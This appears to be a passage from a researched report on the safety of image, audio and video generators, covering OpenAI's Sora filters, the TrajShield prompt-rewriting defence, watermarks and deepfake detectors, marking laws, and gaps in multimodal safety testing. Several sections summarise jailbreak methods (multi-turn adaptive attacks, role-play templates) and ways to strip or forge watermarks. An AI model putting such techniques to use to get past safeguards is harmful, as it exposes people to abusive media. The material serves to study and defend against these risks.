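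OpenAI's filters for Sora 2 checked the prompt, then the video's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the speech. To test the filters, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model trained to comply, and measured how much of the harmful output they caught.

| Content | Harmful content caught | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
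| Sexual, with a likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The second column is useful because OpenAI's 2026 cards for its image generators don't include it. But this card doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the harmless content, so the rates may not match what ordinary users experienced.

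These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Zou and colleagues. If the filters stop 95% of violent clips, no more than about 5% of violent prompts should produce one, but 92% did in Zou's tests. Judging errors can't explain much of this gap, since human annotators put Sora 2's overall rate at 92%, close to the automatic judge's 91%. The researchers may have reached the model by a route with weaker filters, or counted scenes that OpenAI's rules allow, such as a film fight. The 92% rate for public figures fits the first explanation better, because OpenAI said it blocked them.

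Consent also has limits as a safeguard, because a dead person can't opt in or out. A service therefore needs a separate rule about who may decide for them. In October 2025, OpenAI paused generation of videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones.

By March 2026 OpenAI had loosened its rule on uploads. According to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could animate photographs of family and friends after declaring that the people in them had agreed. Consumer Reports had criticised the same weak check in voice cloning. OpenAI tried to compensate with stricter limits on what such videos could show, even stricter limits for children, and a watermark on every shared copy.

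The cameo feature, by then renamed "characters", still offered better protection. People who had registered could see every video that used their likeness, including other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete any of these videos or withdraw permission. Someone who had never used Sora could not check for videos this way, and might not learn that a friend had uploaded their photograph.

OpenAI shut Sora down soon afterwards because it used too much computing power, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026). The product became unavailable on 26 April 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company intends to bring it back. If it does, it will again have to choose between requiring registered consent and relying on the uploader's word.

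### Predicting the clip before making it

Zou and colleagues' defence, also called TrajShield, uses a language model to predict from the prompt what the clip will show. Their example is "two men in a heated argument in a parking lot". No word in it would trigger a filter, but a generator may well turn the argument into a fight to make the story coherent.

TrajShield first separates the scene from the action and notes what the user seems to want. It then writes out the beginning, middle and end of the likely clip, and scores each stage from 0 to 1 on three questions: how harmful it is in itself, how dangerous the change from the previous stage is, and where the story is heading. The highest score counts:

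risk of a stage = max(content, escalation, outlook)

Suppose the men's argument scores 0.1, 0 and 0.4 at the start, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 in the middle. With a threshold of 0.6, the middle is the first stage to exceed it. TrajShield rewrites the prompt from that point so that the men keep shouting but never touch, and keeps the setting, the characters and the opening the same. If no stage exceeds the threshold, TrajShield doesn't change the prompt.

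Across the six services, this cut the average share of harmful clips from 70% to 18%. On Sora 2 the share fell from 91% to 21%, compared with 52% after an ordinary rewrite by a language model and 82% with a list of banned words. The defence also worked against prompts designed to get around filters, of which about 6% to 21% still produced harmful clips.

The evidence on harmless requests is weaker. Zou and colleagues tested 300 descriptions of everyday activities and found that the clips matched them about as well as they did without the defence. Such prompts are unlikely to trigger the defence, however. A director who asks for a staged fight would get a clip of an argument instead, and she may not know why unless the service shows her the rewritten prompt.

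Oddly, Kling produced harmful clips for 64% of the sequential-action prompts when TrajShield ran without its final rewriting method, compared with 28% when Kling had no defence. The earlier steps may spell out an escalation that Kling would not otherwise have shown, or results may vary a lot between runs. The contribution of each step is therefore less certain than the overall improvement.

TrajShield analyzes only text, so it can't check an uploaded photograph or detect when the generated video departs from the predicted story. Three stages may also be too few for a long video. Zou and colleagues suggest combining TrajShield with a check of the finished clip, which would again require generating the video first.

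## Can generated media be identified after release?

Generated media can be identified after release if the company behind the generator marks its output and the mark survives. Checking for the mark can identify a file as generated with very few false alarms. A missing mark doesn't show whether a file was generated, and software that looks for traces of generation in unmarked files makes far more mistakes.

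### Signed metadata

OpenAI uses the C2PA format for provenance metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that developed it. When a service creates a picture, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. It writes a record of which tool made the picture and when, and signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the picture without adding a new signed entry, the hash no longer matches.

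The record can include the company, the model and the time of creation to the second, as in an example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*. But as OpenAI warns, a valid signature doesn't prove that a picture is accurate or shared in the right context. OpenAI's public check also doesn't identify who made the picture. Camera manufacturers are adopting the same format, so it can also document the origin of a genuine photograph.

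Metadata is easy to lose, often by accident. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploading or downloading a file can strip its metadata, and resizing an image or changing its format can break it. A screenshot is a new file, so it has none of the original's metadata.

### Watermark detection as a statistical test

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's system works. After a generator finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder makes small changes to the pixels that people are unlikely to notice. A second network, the decoder, later scores how likely a picture is to contain the watermark. The developers train both networks on pictures altered in many ways, so that the watermark survives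 such changes. The watermark can also carry a message. The version for outside companies holds 136 bits, which can identify the customer whose system made the picture.

AudioSeal is an openly available speech watermark from Meta. Its detector scores each audio sample separately, so it can locate a cloned sentence in an otherwise genuine recording.

Watermark detection is a statistical test because an unmarked file can match the pattern by chance. Suppose a service hides a known 48-bit message in its pictures, and its detector declares a match if at least 41 bits are right. In an unmarked picture, each bit the detector reads should be right about half the time. If the bits are independent, the false positive rate is the number of 48-bit strings with at least 41 matches, divided by the number of all such strings:

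false positive rate = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 in 10 million

Here C(48,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. A platform that checked 4 billion unmarked pictures would therefore get roughly 1,250 false alarms. That is a tiny share, but each could be a genuine photograph that the platform labels as AI-generated.

The rule also determines how much editing the watermark can survive. If each bit still has a 90% chance of being read correctly after editing, about 90% of marked pictures reach 41 matches, but if that chance falls to 80%, only 23% do.

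The false positive rate may be higher than this calculation suggests. Gowal and colleagues point out that the bits a detector reads from unmarked pictures usually don't behave like fair coin flips. If each bit matched 55% of the time instead of 50%, the same rule would produce about 31,000 false alarms instead of 1,250.

They prefer to measure the error on real unmarked pictures. For a new picture, they count how many of n unmarked test pictures score at least as high:

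p = (1 + number scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

A small p means that an unmarked picture would rarely score so high. But with n test pictures, p can't be smaller than 1 / (n + 1), so guaranteeing a false positive rate of 3 in 10 million by this method requires more than 3 million test pictures. The detector can also decline to give a verdict on doubtful cases.

### Do watermarks survive ordinary editing?

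Gowal and colleagues tested the external version of SynthID and several other watermarks on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit, including compression, rotation, filters and added text. The table shows the share of watermarked images each detector caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Watermark | Edits of random strength | Edits at maximum strength | Combined edits at maximum strength |
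|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98% |
| WAM (Meta) | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 27% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 70% | 60% | 7% |

SynthID performed excellently in this test, but its own developers ran the test and had designed SynthID to withstand such edits. The false positive rate of 0.1% would also produce 4 million false alarms among 4 billion unmarked pictures. A large platform would need a much stricter threshold, and the table doesn't show how many edited pictures SynthID would detect at that threshold.

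Outside tests have found that detectors can miss AI-generated images after the kinds of changes people make in everyday use. In July 2026, Reuters made 40 images with a Meta generator and ran them through Meta's detector, which looks for a watermark called Content Seal. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after they were cropped to between a third and a half of their size, according to OODA Loop's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing an image made with Google's AI. That single failure doesn't show how often the detector misses such photographs, but people often share pictures by photographing a screen.

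A determined person can remove a watermark, and Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. Someone could also add a fake watermark to a genuine photograph to make real evidence look generated. To guard against this, Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company also keep compact descriptions of the images it generates and accept a watermark only if the picture matches one.

### Detectors that look for traces

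Most pictures and recordings that journalists and platforms have to check carry no mark. The alternative is a classifier trained on real and generated examples, which looks for statistical traces such as unnatural textures or mismatched lips and speech. A common measure of such detectors is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. AUC is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing.

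*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious on social networks or sent to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,420 clips of people speaking, made for the set with seven recent video generators, and 271 real clips. The table compares results on these sets with those on older laboratory sets.

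| Study | Medium | Detector | AUC on older sets | AUC on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Video | GenConViT | 96% | 63% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Audio | P3 | 100% | 58% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Images | UFD | 94% | 56% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video | DFD-FCG | 94% | 50% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video | GenD-PE | 90% | 70% |

The first three were the best freely available detectors for their medium in the 2024 test, and GenD-PE was the best of nine in *DF26*. Part of the drop comes from outdated training data. All nine detectors in *DF26* were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, whereas the new clips are entirely synthetic. When Chandra and colleagues retrained GenConViT on some of their newer media, its AUC rose from 63% to 82%. Detectors need frequent retraining as generators change.

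Commercial detectors did better on the 2024 media. The best judged 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers sometimes labelled a recording as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. People had submitted much of the material because they couldn't judge it themselves, so it was harder than average. Background music reduced the retrained audio detectors' accuracy by 18%.

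The best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes it was tested on, and its results imply a false positive rate of about 1%, similar to Hive AI's rate on forged documents. If one image in 100 on a feed were fake, most of the images the detector flagged would be real. A platform can use such a detector to choose images for people to review, but shouldn't label posts based on its output alone.

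*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos, all political content from social media between 2018 and 2025. The best commercial tool judged 93.5% of images correctly, but the best result on video was 77.3%. Labelling every video fake would have scored higher, because 81.5% of them were fake. GPT-5 had a higher AUC on video (85%) than any of the three commercial detectors, but general models that can search the web may find a fact-check instead of signs of fakery in the video itself.

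*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. Commercial tools typically did best, followed by general multimodal models and then most freely available detectors. Some detectors gave fakes higher scores than genuine images but still classified images poorly because their default threshold was badly set. Someone checking a single suspicious picture cannot notice this problem.

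People also struggle to spot fakes from the newest generators. In *DF26*, participants caught 52.6% of the fake clips, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% on two older sets. They recognised 76% of the real clips. The clips were silent and five seconds long, so a viewer with sound and context might do better. The researchers also made the clips for the test, so the results don't show how well people or detectors handle the videos that spread online.

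### Who adds marks, and who shows them?

Marking has spread quickly among large companies. Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*. That month, OpenAI added SynthID to its images alongside the C2PA metadata it had used since 2024. OpenAI reasoned that metadata carries more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. It extended SynthID to audio in July and its provenance work to text in the EU in October. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners.

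The public still can't check a picture against every company's marks in one place. OpenAI's tool covers only OpenAI's output, and Meta and TikTok have their own detectors. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies. Seven companies appeared to have none, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the detectors they found recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

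Social networks often do not tell users about marks that are present. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of them (33%). Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*).

| Platform | Share of AI-generated posts labelled, March 2026 |
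|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Incompatible formats explain some of the failures. Meta's generator recorded the origin of its images in a metadata field that Instagram recognised in some cases but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Fixing this should be much easier than detecting unmarked fakes, because the platforms only have to read a field that is already in the file.

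### The EU's marking duties

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of generators must mark their output so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses a generator to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of generators already on the market before that date until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*.

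COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the duties don't require anyone to mark content that was already in circulation, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible. Years of unmarked images will therefore stay online. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

In June, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code that sets out practical steps for complying. By August, 82 organisations had signed the part that commits them to offering a detector.

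California's AI Transparency Act took effect at about the same time and covers generators with more than a million monthly users. In 2027 and 2028 it will extend to large platforms, sites that host generators, and device makers, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Duties on platforms could help more than better watermarks, since the audits found that many labels go missing there.

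### What marking can't do, and why it has defenders

Marking generated media does little for victims of non-consensual intimate imagery, because a fake nude humiliates the person it shows even when viewers know it is fake. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites a South Korean education ministry count of 799 students and 31 teachers victimised by deepfake videos in one year. Victims need such videos removed, and would have been better off if the generator had refused to make them. A watermark might lead investigators to the service that made a video, but operators of nudification sites, which the EU now bans, have little reason to add one.

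People who run open-weight models can also skip the marking step, as they can other safeguards, so marking rules can't bind them. A forger can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output.

Lin and colleagues warn that labels might make unlabelled fakes more convincing by leading users to trust everything without a label. Suppose 20% of the images on a platform are AI-generated. If the platform labels half of those AI-generated images, 11% of the unlabelled images are AI-generated. If it labels only 14% of them, as Instagram did in Indicator's test, the figure is 18%, so users can infer almost nothing from a missing label because the share is close to the 20% among all images.

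Defenders of marking can reply that most people who share generated images aren't forgers and have no reason to remove a mark. A joke image often loses its caption as people repost it, and a surviving watermark lets a journalist establish where the image came from without relying on a detector that might be wrong. Cameras that sign their photographs could also help honest people prove that their evidence is real.

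Gowal and colleagues also argue that detecting fakes from their traces is likely to get harder as generators improve. A watermark doesn't depend on a generator's flaws, so it can still identify a generated picture that looks perfect. This is a good reason for large services to mark everything they produce, even though a determined forger can avoid the marks.

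## How does safety testing compare with that of text models?

Text models undergo a wider range of safety tests than image, audio and video generators, although researchers have built many tests for these media since 2023. Despite this wider testing, even the best text models are still vulnerable to many known attacks.

### The count up to 2023

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. The vast majority assessed only text, four assessed audio output, and none assessed video.

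The survey team searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and developers' system cards, all in English, and invited other researchers to send in evaluations they had missed. They included publications that contained an evaluation and reported results from a generative system. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a scoring rule, or a method such as red teaming or a study of people using a product. They left out existing tests for harmful videos, including one for religious hate speech on YouTube, because nobody had applied them to a generator.

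The survey sorted the evaluations into six risk areas:

| Risk area | Example |
|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | A generator draws only Christian churches when asked for "a house of worship" |
| Misinformation | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moves the stock market |
| Information and safety | A model leaks private images from its training data |
| Malicious use | Someone makes deepfakes cheaply and in large numbers |
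| Human autonomy and integrity | A chatbot gains a person's trust and nudges them into unsafe behaviour |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | A company underpays the people who label its data |

The 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity covered a narrow part of the subject. About 23% measured how a model associates two genders with occupations, and six of those measured nothing else. Few covered age, religion, disability, nationality or social class. The last three areas in the table had the fewest evaluations.

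Most evaluations also looked only at what a model produces, and few studied how people respond to it or how it affects society. Weidinger and colleagues, who published an earlier version of the survey, use misinformation as an example. Testing the model alone shows how often it produces false content, but researchers need human participants to find out whether people believe that content, and a study of society to measure its effect on trust in the media. For forged pictures, the refusal rates in *FVH-Bench* are evidence about the model alone, and the students who tried to tell generated documents from real ones provided some evidence about how people respond, but there is still little evidence about the effects on society.

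### What has changed since

The survey describes the field as it was in 2023. At least four safety benchmarks for video generators have appeared since: T2VSafetyBench in 2024, the video part of VMDT in 2025, and SafeGen-Bench and Multi2AV-Safety in 2026. For audio, TTA-Bench covers generators of sound effects, and VoxSafeBench covers voice assistants. AudioSafetyBench, also new, tests how well software recognises harmful clips rather than how often generators make them.

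These examples show that some safety tests for video models now exist. They can't show whether text's share of all safety tests has fallen, because text testing has grown too. For example, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five text benchmarks, four of which date from 2024.

The word "multimodal" can also make the growth look larger than it is. Many multimodal benchmarks give a chat model an image and score its written answer, which is useful but doesn't test the images a model generates. MemeSafetyBench, for example, tests whether a model responds safely to harmful memes. Weidinger and colleagues classified evaluations by output, so they would have counted it as a text evaluation.

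### Two system cards

OpenAI published safety results for an image generator and two text models within a month of each other, so they can be compared more directly. The table lists the subjects covered in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) alongside those in its card for Images 2.5. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads.

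| Subject | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Challenging prompts, with a separate test for users under 18 | One set of adversarial prompts, scored in nine categories |
| Getting around safeguards | Jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns, prompt injection | Some jailbreak attempts, included in the "other" category |
| Uploaded pictures | A test of vision | Some image-based requests, also in "other" |
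| Health | General and mental health, including simulated users | None reported |
| Invented facts | A test of hallucinations | None reported |
| Behaviour as an agent | Obeying restrictions and warnings, not deceiving users | None reported |

Some of these differences are reasonable. An image generator doesn't carry out long tasks on a computer, so there is little point in testing whether it obeys restrictions while doing so. But other tests in the middle column would make sense for pictures. OpenAI says Images 2.5 makes more accurate infographics, and an infographic with the wrong dose of a medicine could do as much harm as a wrong answer in text. People also edit pictures over several rounds, so they can build up to a harmful request just as they can in a written conversation.

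The lack of a test for young users is harder to justify. OpenAI's August 2026 update on two earlier text models describes tests for under-18s that draw on real use and cover self-harm, eating disorders, age-restricted goods, graphic violence and sexual content. Most of these subjects are at least as troubling in pictures. The Images 2.5 card mentions several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories "around minors" but gives no results. It also reports no test of demographic bias or memorisation.

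A list of subjects is only a rough measure of testing, since one heading may cover 20 prompts and another 20,000. The company may also have run tests that it didn't include in a published card. Both cards also have successors. OpenAI lists a card for Images 2.6, and in November it published one for the GPT-6.2 text models.

### Biology questions answered in a picture

OpenAI also tests whether its models could help someone cause severe harm. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on such risks, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs stronger safeguards.

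To test Images 2.5, OpenAI took existing biology and cybersecurity questions for language models and had the image generator draw its answers. Each picture had to contain a scratchpad, where the model wrote out its reasoning, and a final answer. Graders judged only the final answer, using the same criteria as in the text version. Neither of the two Images 2.5 models reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't test for self-improvement because image models can't write and run code in a way that would make it possible.

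This is a clever way to reuse a text test, but the card gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the models came to the threshold. The method may also underestimate what a model knows. If a generator works out the right answer to 70% of the questions but writes it legibly only 90% of the time, it would score 63% (0.70 × 0.90), assuming the two are independent. The limited room for reasoning in a picture could lower the score further.

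More importantly, the test measures whether the generator can answer a question in words, and people can already get written answers from a chat model. A generator would add something like a clear diagram of a procedure. In *FVH-Bench*, raters found harmful images more useful than text versions of the same requests, which suggests that a test graded only on written answers could miss part of the risk.

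OpenAI applies its safeguards for High biological capability to Images 2.5 as a precaution. It also tested the model that screens images for biological misuse and found recall and precision comparable to those of the text system, but it did not publish the figures.

Text models get a more detailed assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological evaluations for the High level and the Critical level above it. It also covers cybersecurity and self-improvement, and describes how someone might misuse the models in biology and chemistry. The extra effort seems sensible, since a text model is much more likely to give someone dangerous technical help.

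### Seven models in three settings

In one study, Ma and colleagues tested the safety of five chat models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Doubao 1.8, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL) on text alone and on text combined with pictures. They also tested two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Higher scores in the table indicate safer results.

| Setting | Models | Standard benchmarks | Under attack | Compliance with regulations |
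|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Five chat models | 67% to 92% | 31% to 54% | 46% to 90% |
| Text and pictures in, text out | Five chat models | 68% to 92% | 59% to 97% | Not tested |
| Image generation | Nano Banana Pro | 60% | 54% | 66% |
| Image generation | Seedream 4.5 | 48% | 20% | 58% |

On standard benchmarks, both image generators scored below every chat model. This doesn't show that image generators are less safe, because each setting had its own benchmarks and the image generators were different models. The closest match is between Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro, Google's image version of Gemini 3 Pro. On standard benchmarks, the chat model scored 88% for text and the image generator scored 60%. Under attack, the image generator scored higher, at 54% compared with 41% for the chat model. Because the order depends on the test, these scores don't show which medium is safer.

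The prompts also differed in difficulty. For three of the five text benchmarks, the researchers used a Qwen model to remove easy prompts and then sampled 100 of the rest. They didn't filter the benchmarks that combined text and pictures. Filtering lowers every model's score, and it may have lowered Qwen3-VL's more than the others' if related models make similar mistakes. Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on a filtered test of social bias, where the others scored between 70% and 99%. But it did about as well as its competitors on the other two filtered benchmarks, so the filter may not explain the low score.

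Ma and colleagues tested text models with 100 harmful requests, applying 30 known attacks to each, such as role play, code and foreign languages. GPT-5.2 did best, with 54% of its answers judged safe. But it withstood all 30 attacks for only six of the 100 requests, and two of the other models didn't do so for any. The most effective attacks ran over several turns and adapted to the model's replies. Fixed templates, such as telling the model to play a character without rules, worked less well.

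The image generators' safety scores also fell under attack, Nano Banana Pro's by six percentage points and Seedream's by 28. Ma and colleagues suggest that the drops differ because Nano Banana Pro often responds to a harmful request with a harmless picture, while Seedream relies on blocking requests and has little protection against those that get through. This explanation is a hypothesis because the comparison covers only two generators, though OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 also show that harmless substitutes can prevent many violations.

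Even this study tested text models most broadly. It used prompts in 18 languages only for text models, and GPT-5.2 scored 77.5% on those prompts, compared with 92% on the standard text benchmarks. Users can request images in those languages too, so the study left a likely weakness of image models untested.

### What text tests miss when reused

Reusing a text test for another medium saves time and makes results easier to compare, but it can also carry over the test's flaws. Rauh and colleagues give the example of Winogender and WinoBias, two 2018 benchmarks originally designed to check how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence about a nurse and a patient, a biased model might assume that "she" is the nurse. Developers later used these benchmarks as general tests of social bias, and OpenAI drew on them when it examined DALL·E 2.

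Focusing on gender and occupation makes sense for a test of pronouns but not for a general test of bias. Yet new image tests that didn't reuse any text prompts had the same narrow focus. Beauty standards and body image received less attention, although pictures show them far more directly than text does.

Images also often have to show details that text can leave out. A chat model can write about "a doctor" without mentioning gender, but an image generator usually has to draw a particular person. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar point about weddings, since the word leaves the culture open while any picture shows particular clothes and customs. A text model can therefore pass a bias test by using neutral wording that has no equivalent in a picture.

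Some text tests were also poor to begin with. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test of stereotypes that included the mostly harmless pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". An image test built from the same pairs would penalise a generator for drawing a Norwegian fisherman with a salmon. Rauh and colleagues recommend finding out what a test was for before reusing it, and treating it as a starting point for a new test.

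### Turning pictures and sound into words

Another shortcut is to turn the output into text and apply an ordinary text test. A speech recogniser can transcribe a recording, and a captioning model can describe a picture. This works well when the harm is in the words, as with a spoken threat or written instructions in a diagram. But a transcript loses sarcasm and voice imitation. Similarly, splitting a video into frames for image tests loses the order of events.

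The converter also adds its own mistakes. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a captioning model that tends to describe people on motorcycles as men. Suppose a generator draws 50 men and 50 women on motorcycles, and the captioning model describes 30% of the women as men. The captions would show 65 men and 35 women, so testers would find a skew that isn't in the pictures. If the generator instead drew 30 men and 70 women, the same error rate would produce captions showing 51 men and 49 women, and testers would miss a real skew toward women.

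A tester can detect this problem by having people label a sample of the original pictures. This takes more work than using captions alone, but far less than labelling every picture.

### Models as judges

Rauh and colleagues saw model judges as a quick way to cover more risks, though in 2023 work on them was limited to text. Judges that can process images are now standard in image testing, so this shortcut has done more than the other two to make large tests possible. It also spares people from looking at disturbing material.

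Using models as judges makes results harder to reproduce. Many judges are commercial models that their owners update, so the same picture may get a different label a year later. A judge built on the same base model as the system it tests may also fail to recognise the same harmful content, such as a hateful symbol, so that the generator draws the symbol and the judge labels the picture safe.

The study by Ma and colleagues shows why people need to check a judge's labels even for text. Their judge, a version of Qwen, classed 81% of GPT-5.2's answers under attack as refusals but only 54% as safe, so it must have labelled at least 27% as both refusals and unsafe. The researchers explain that a model can begin by refusing and then give harmful information anyway. That does happen, but it would be surprising in more than a quarter of answers, and some of these labels may be wrong.

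Safety is harder to judge in images, audio and video than in text. The AI models that labelled clips for Multi2AV-Safety agreed with each other far less often than the human experts did. For video with sound, I would not rely on a model judge without a human check.

### More tests or safer models?

A count of tests is more useful for finding gaps than for judging how good the tests are. If no test exists for a certain harm in video, a developer has nothing ready to use. But Rauh and colleagues found that even 95 tests of representation and toxicity may leave much of the subject untested. They also did not assess the quality of the evaluations they counted, so careless and careful tests counted equally.

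A well-tested model can still be unsafe. GPT-5.2, whose developer publishes long safety assessments of its text models, had the best results of the five chat models, but for 94 of the 100 harmful requests, at least one known attack still worked. Testing can reveal such weaknesses, but the developer then has to repair them, delay the release or withdraw the model.

In the Grok episode, users could get the images with a simple request, so a lack of sophisticated tests was not the main problem either.

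## Why does the safety of these models receive less research?

By the end of 2023, researchers had published far fewer safety tests for images, audio and video than for text. Funding and staffing may follow the same pattern, but the main counts don't break them down by medium. Image, audio and video generators came into wide use later than text models, and their output costs more to judge. This helps explain the shortage of video tests but not the shortage of audio tests. Commercial incentives and concern about catastrophic risk probably also contribute.

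### What the counts cover

Rauh and colleagues called this shortage the "modality gap". Their review is still the most direct evidence for it, although they counted safety tests rather than funding or the number of researchers.

AI safety research as a whole has grown quickly. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). *Brainrot* (2026), which covers a similar set of conferences, puts the 2025 figure at more than 2,000 papers, or about 12%. Most of the difference is probably due to how each paper defines safety. Silva counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classed discrimination and privacy as ethics, so a study of stereotyped portraits or memorised photographs would not count as safety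 research.

Neither figure shows how many of the papers concern pictures or sound. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, but its sample can't be used to compare media because the search deliberately emphasised text. The search terms included "language model" and "GPT" but not "diffusion" or "text-to-speech".

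Surveys of the literature give only a rough idea of how safety research is divided between language models and image, audio and video models. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) draws on more than 900 papers about language models and the agents built on them. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats diffusion models as one of six types of model with their own safety research.

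The staff figures have a similar problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. It sorts about 70 organisations into categories such as language-model safety and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). It has no category for media and lists no company that mainly makes image, audio or video generators. But the search was for groups that contribute to the safety of artificial general intelligence, so a team that designs watermarks or detects abuse images would normally fall outside it, however large the team was.

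Some grants for work on the most advanced models are large. The research group FAR.AI received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). One group's funding doesn't show how funders divide their money between types of media, and neither do the counts above.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) state that some media have more potential for misuse and less research on safeguards than others. Their main example is voice cloning, which can restore a patient's lost voice but also helps scammers. They base this claim on expert judgement and don't count studies. Their detailed comparison covers four language models, and they note that developers publish little about some audio and video releases.

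### How often audio researchers discuss harm

In *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*, Barnett (2023) checked whether researchers mention possible harm at all. Barnett screened 884 papers from the previous five years and kept the 171 that were mainly about generating audio. Of these, 112 (65%) described a benefit to society and only 16 (9%) described a possible harm.

Most of those 16 gave the subject three sentences or fewer. Only two of the 32 text-to-speech papers mentioned any harm, although nearly all such systems carry the same risks of impersonation. Two of the 77 music papers discussed copyright. However, two research teams considered the danger serious enough to withhold their models or code.

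The review has no matching figure for text or images, so it can't show that audio researchers were more careless than others. One person also did all the coding. But the review does weaken the explanation that safety gets less research because testing is expensive. Adding a paragraph about fraud to a paper takes almost no work, so the expense of testing can't be why 91% of the papers mentioned no harm.

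Barnett also reports that the same search would have returned 3,099 papers on text and 5,287 on vision. Like the 884, these totals include many irrelevant papers, but they suggest that many researchers were working on generated images and that the shortage was specifically in safety work.

### Did text simply come first?

Weidinger and colleagues attribute the emphasis on text partly to the earlier spread of text models. If that is the main reason, safety tests for other media should multiply as generators for each become popular. Images and video fit this pattern. Researchers published the image safety benchmark I2P in the year Stable Diffusion came out, and safety benchmarks for video generators began to appear in 2024.

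The lack of safety research on audio models is harder to explain by their later development. According to Barnett, advances usually reach text first, then images, then audio, but the delay can be short. The transformer, the network design behind most chat models, appeared for text in 2017, for images in June 2018 and for music soon afterwards. Researchers had written at least 171 papers on generating audio by early 2023, yet Rauh and colleagues found only four safety evaluations of audio output by the end of that year.

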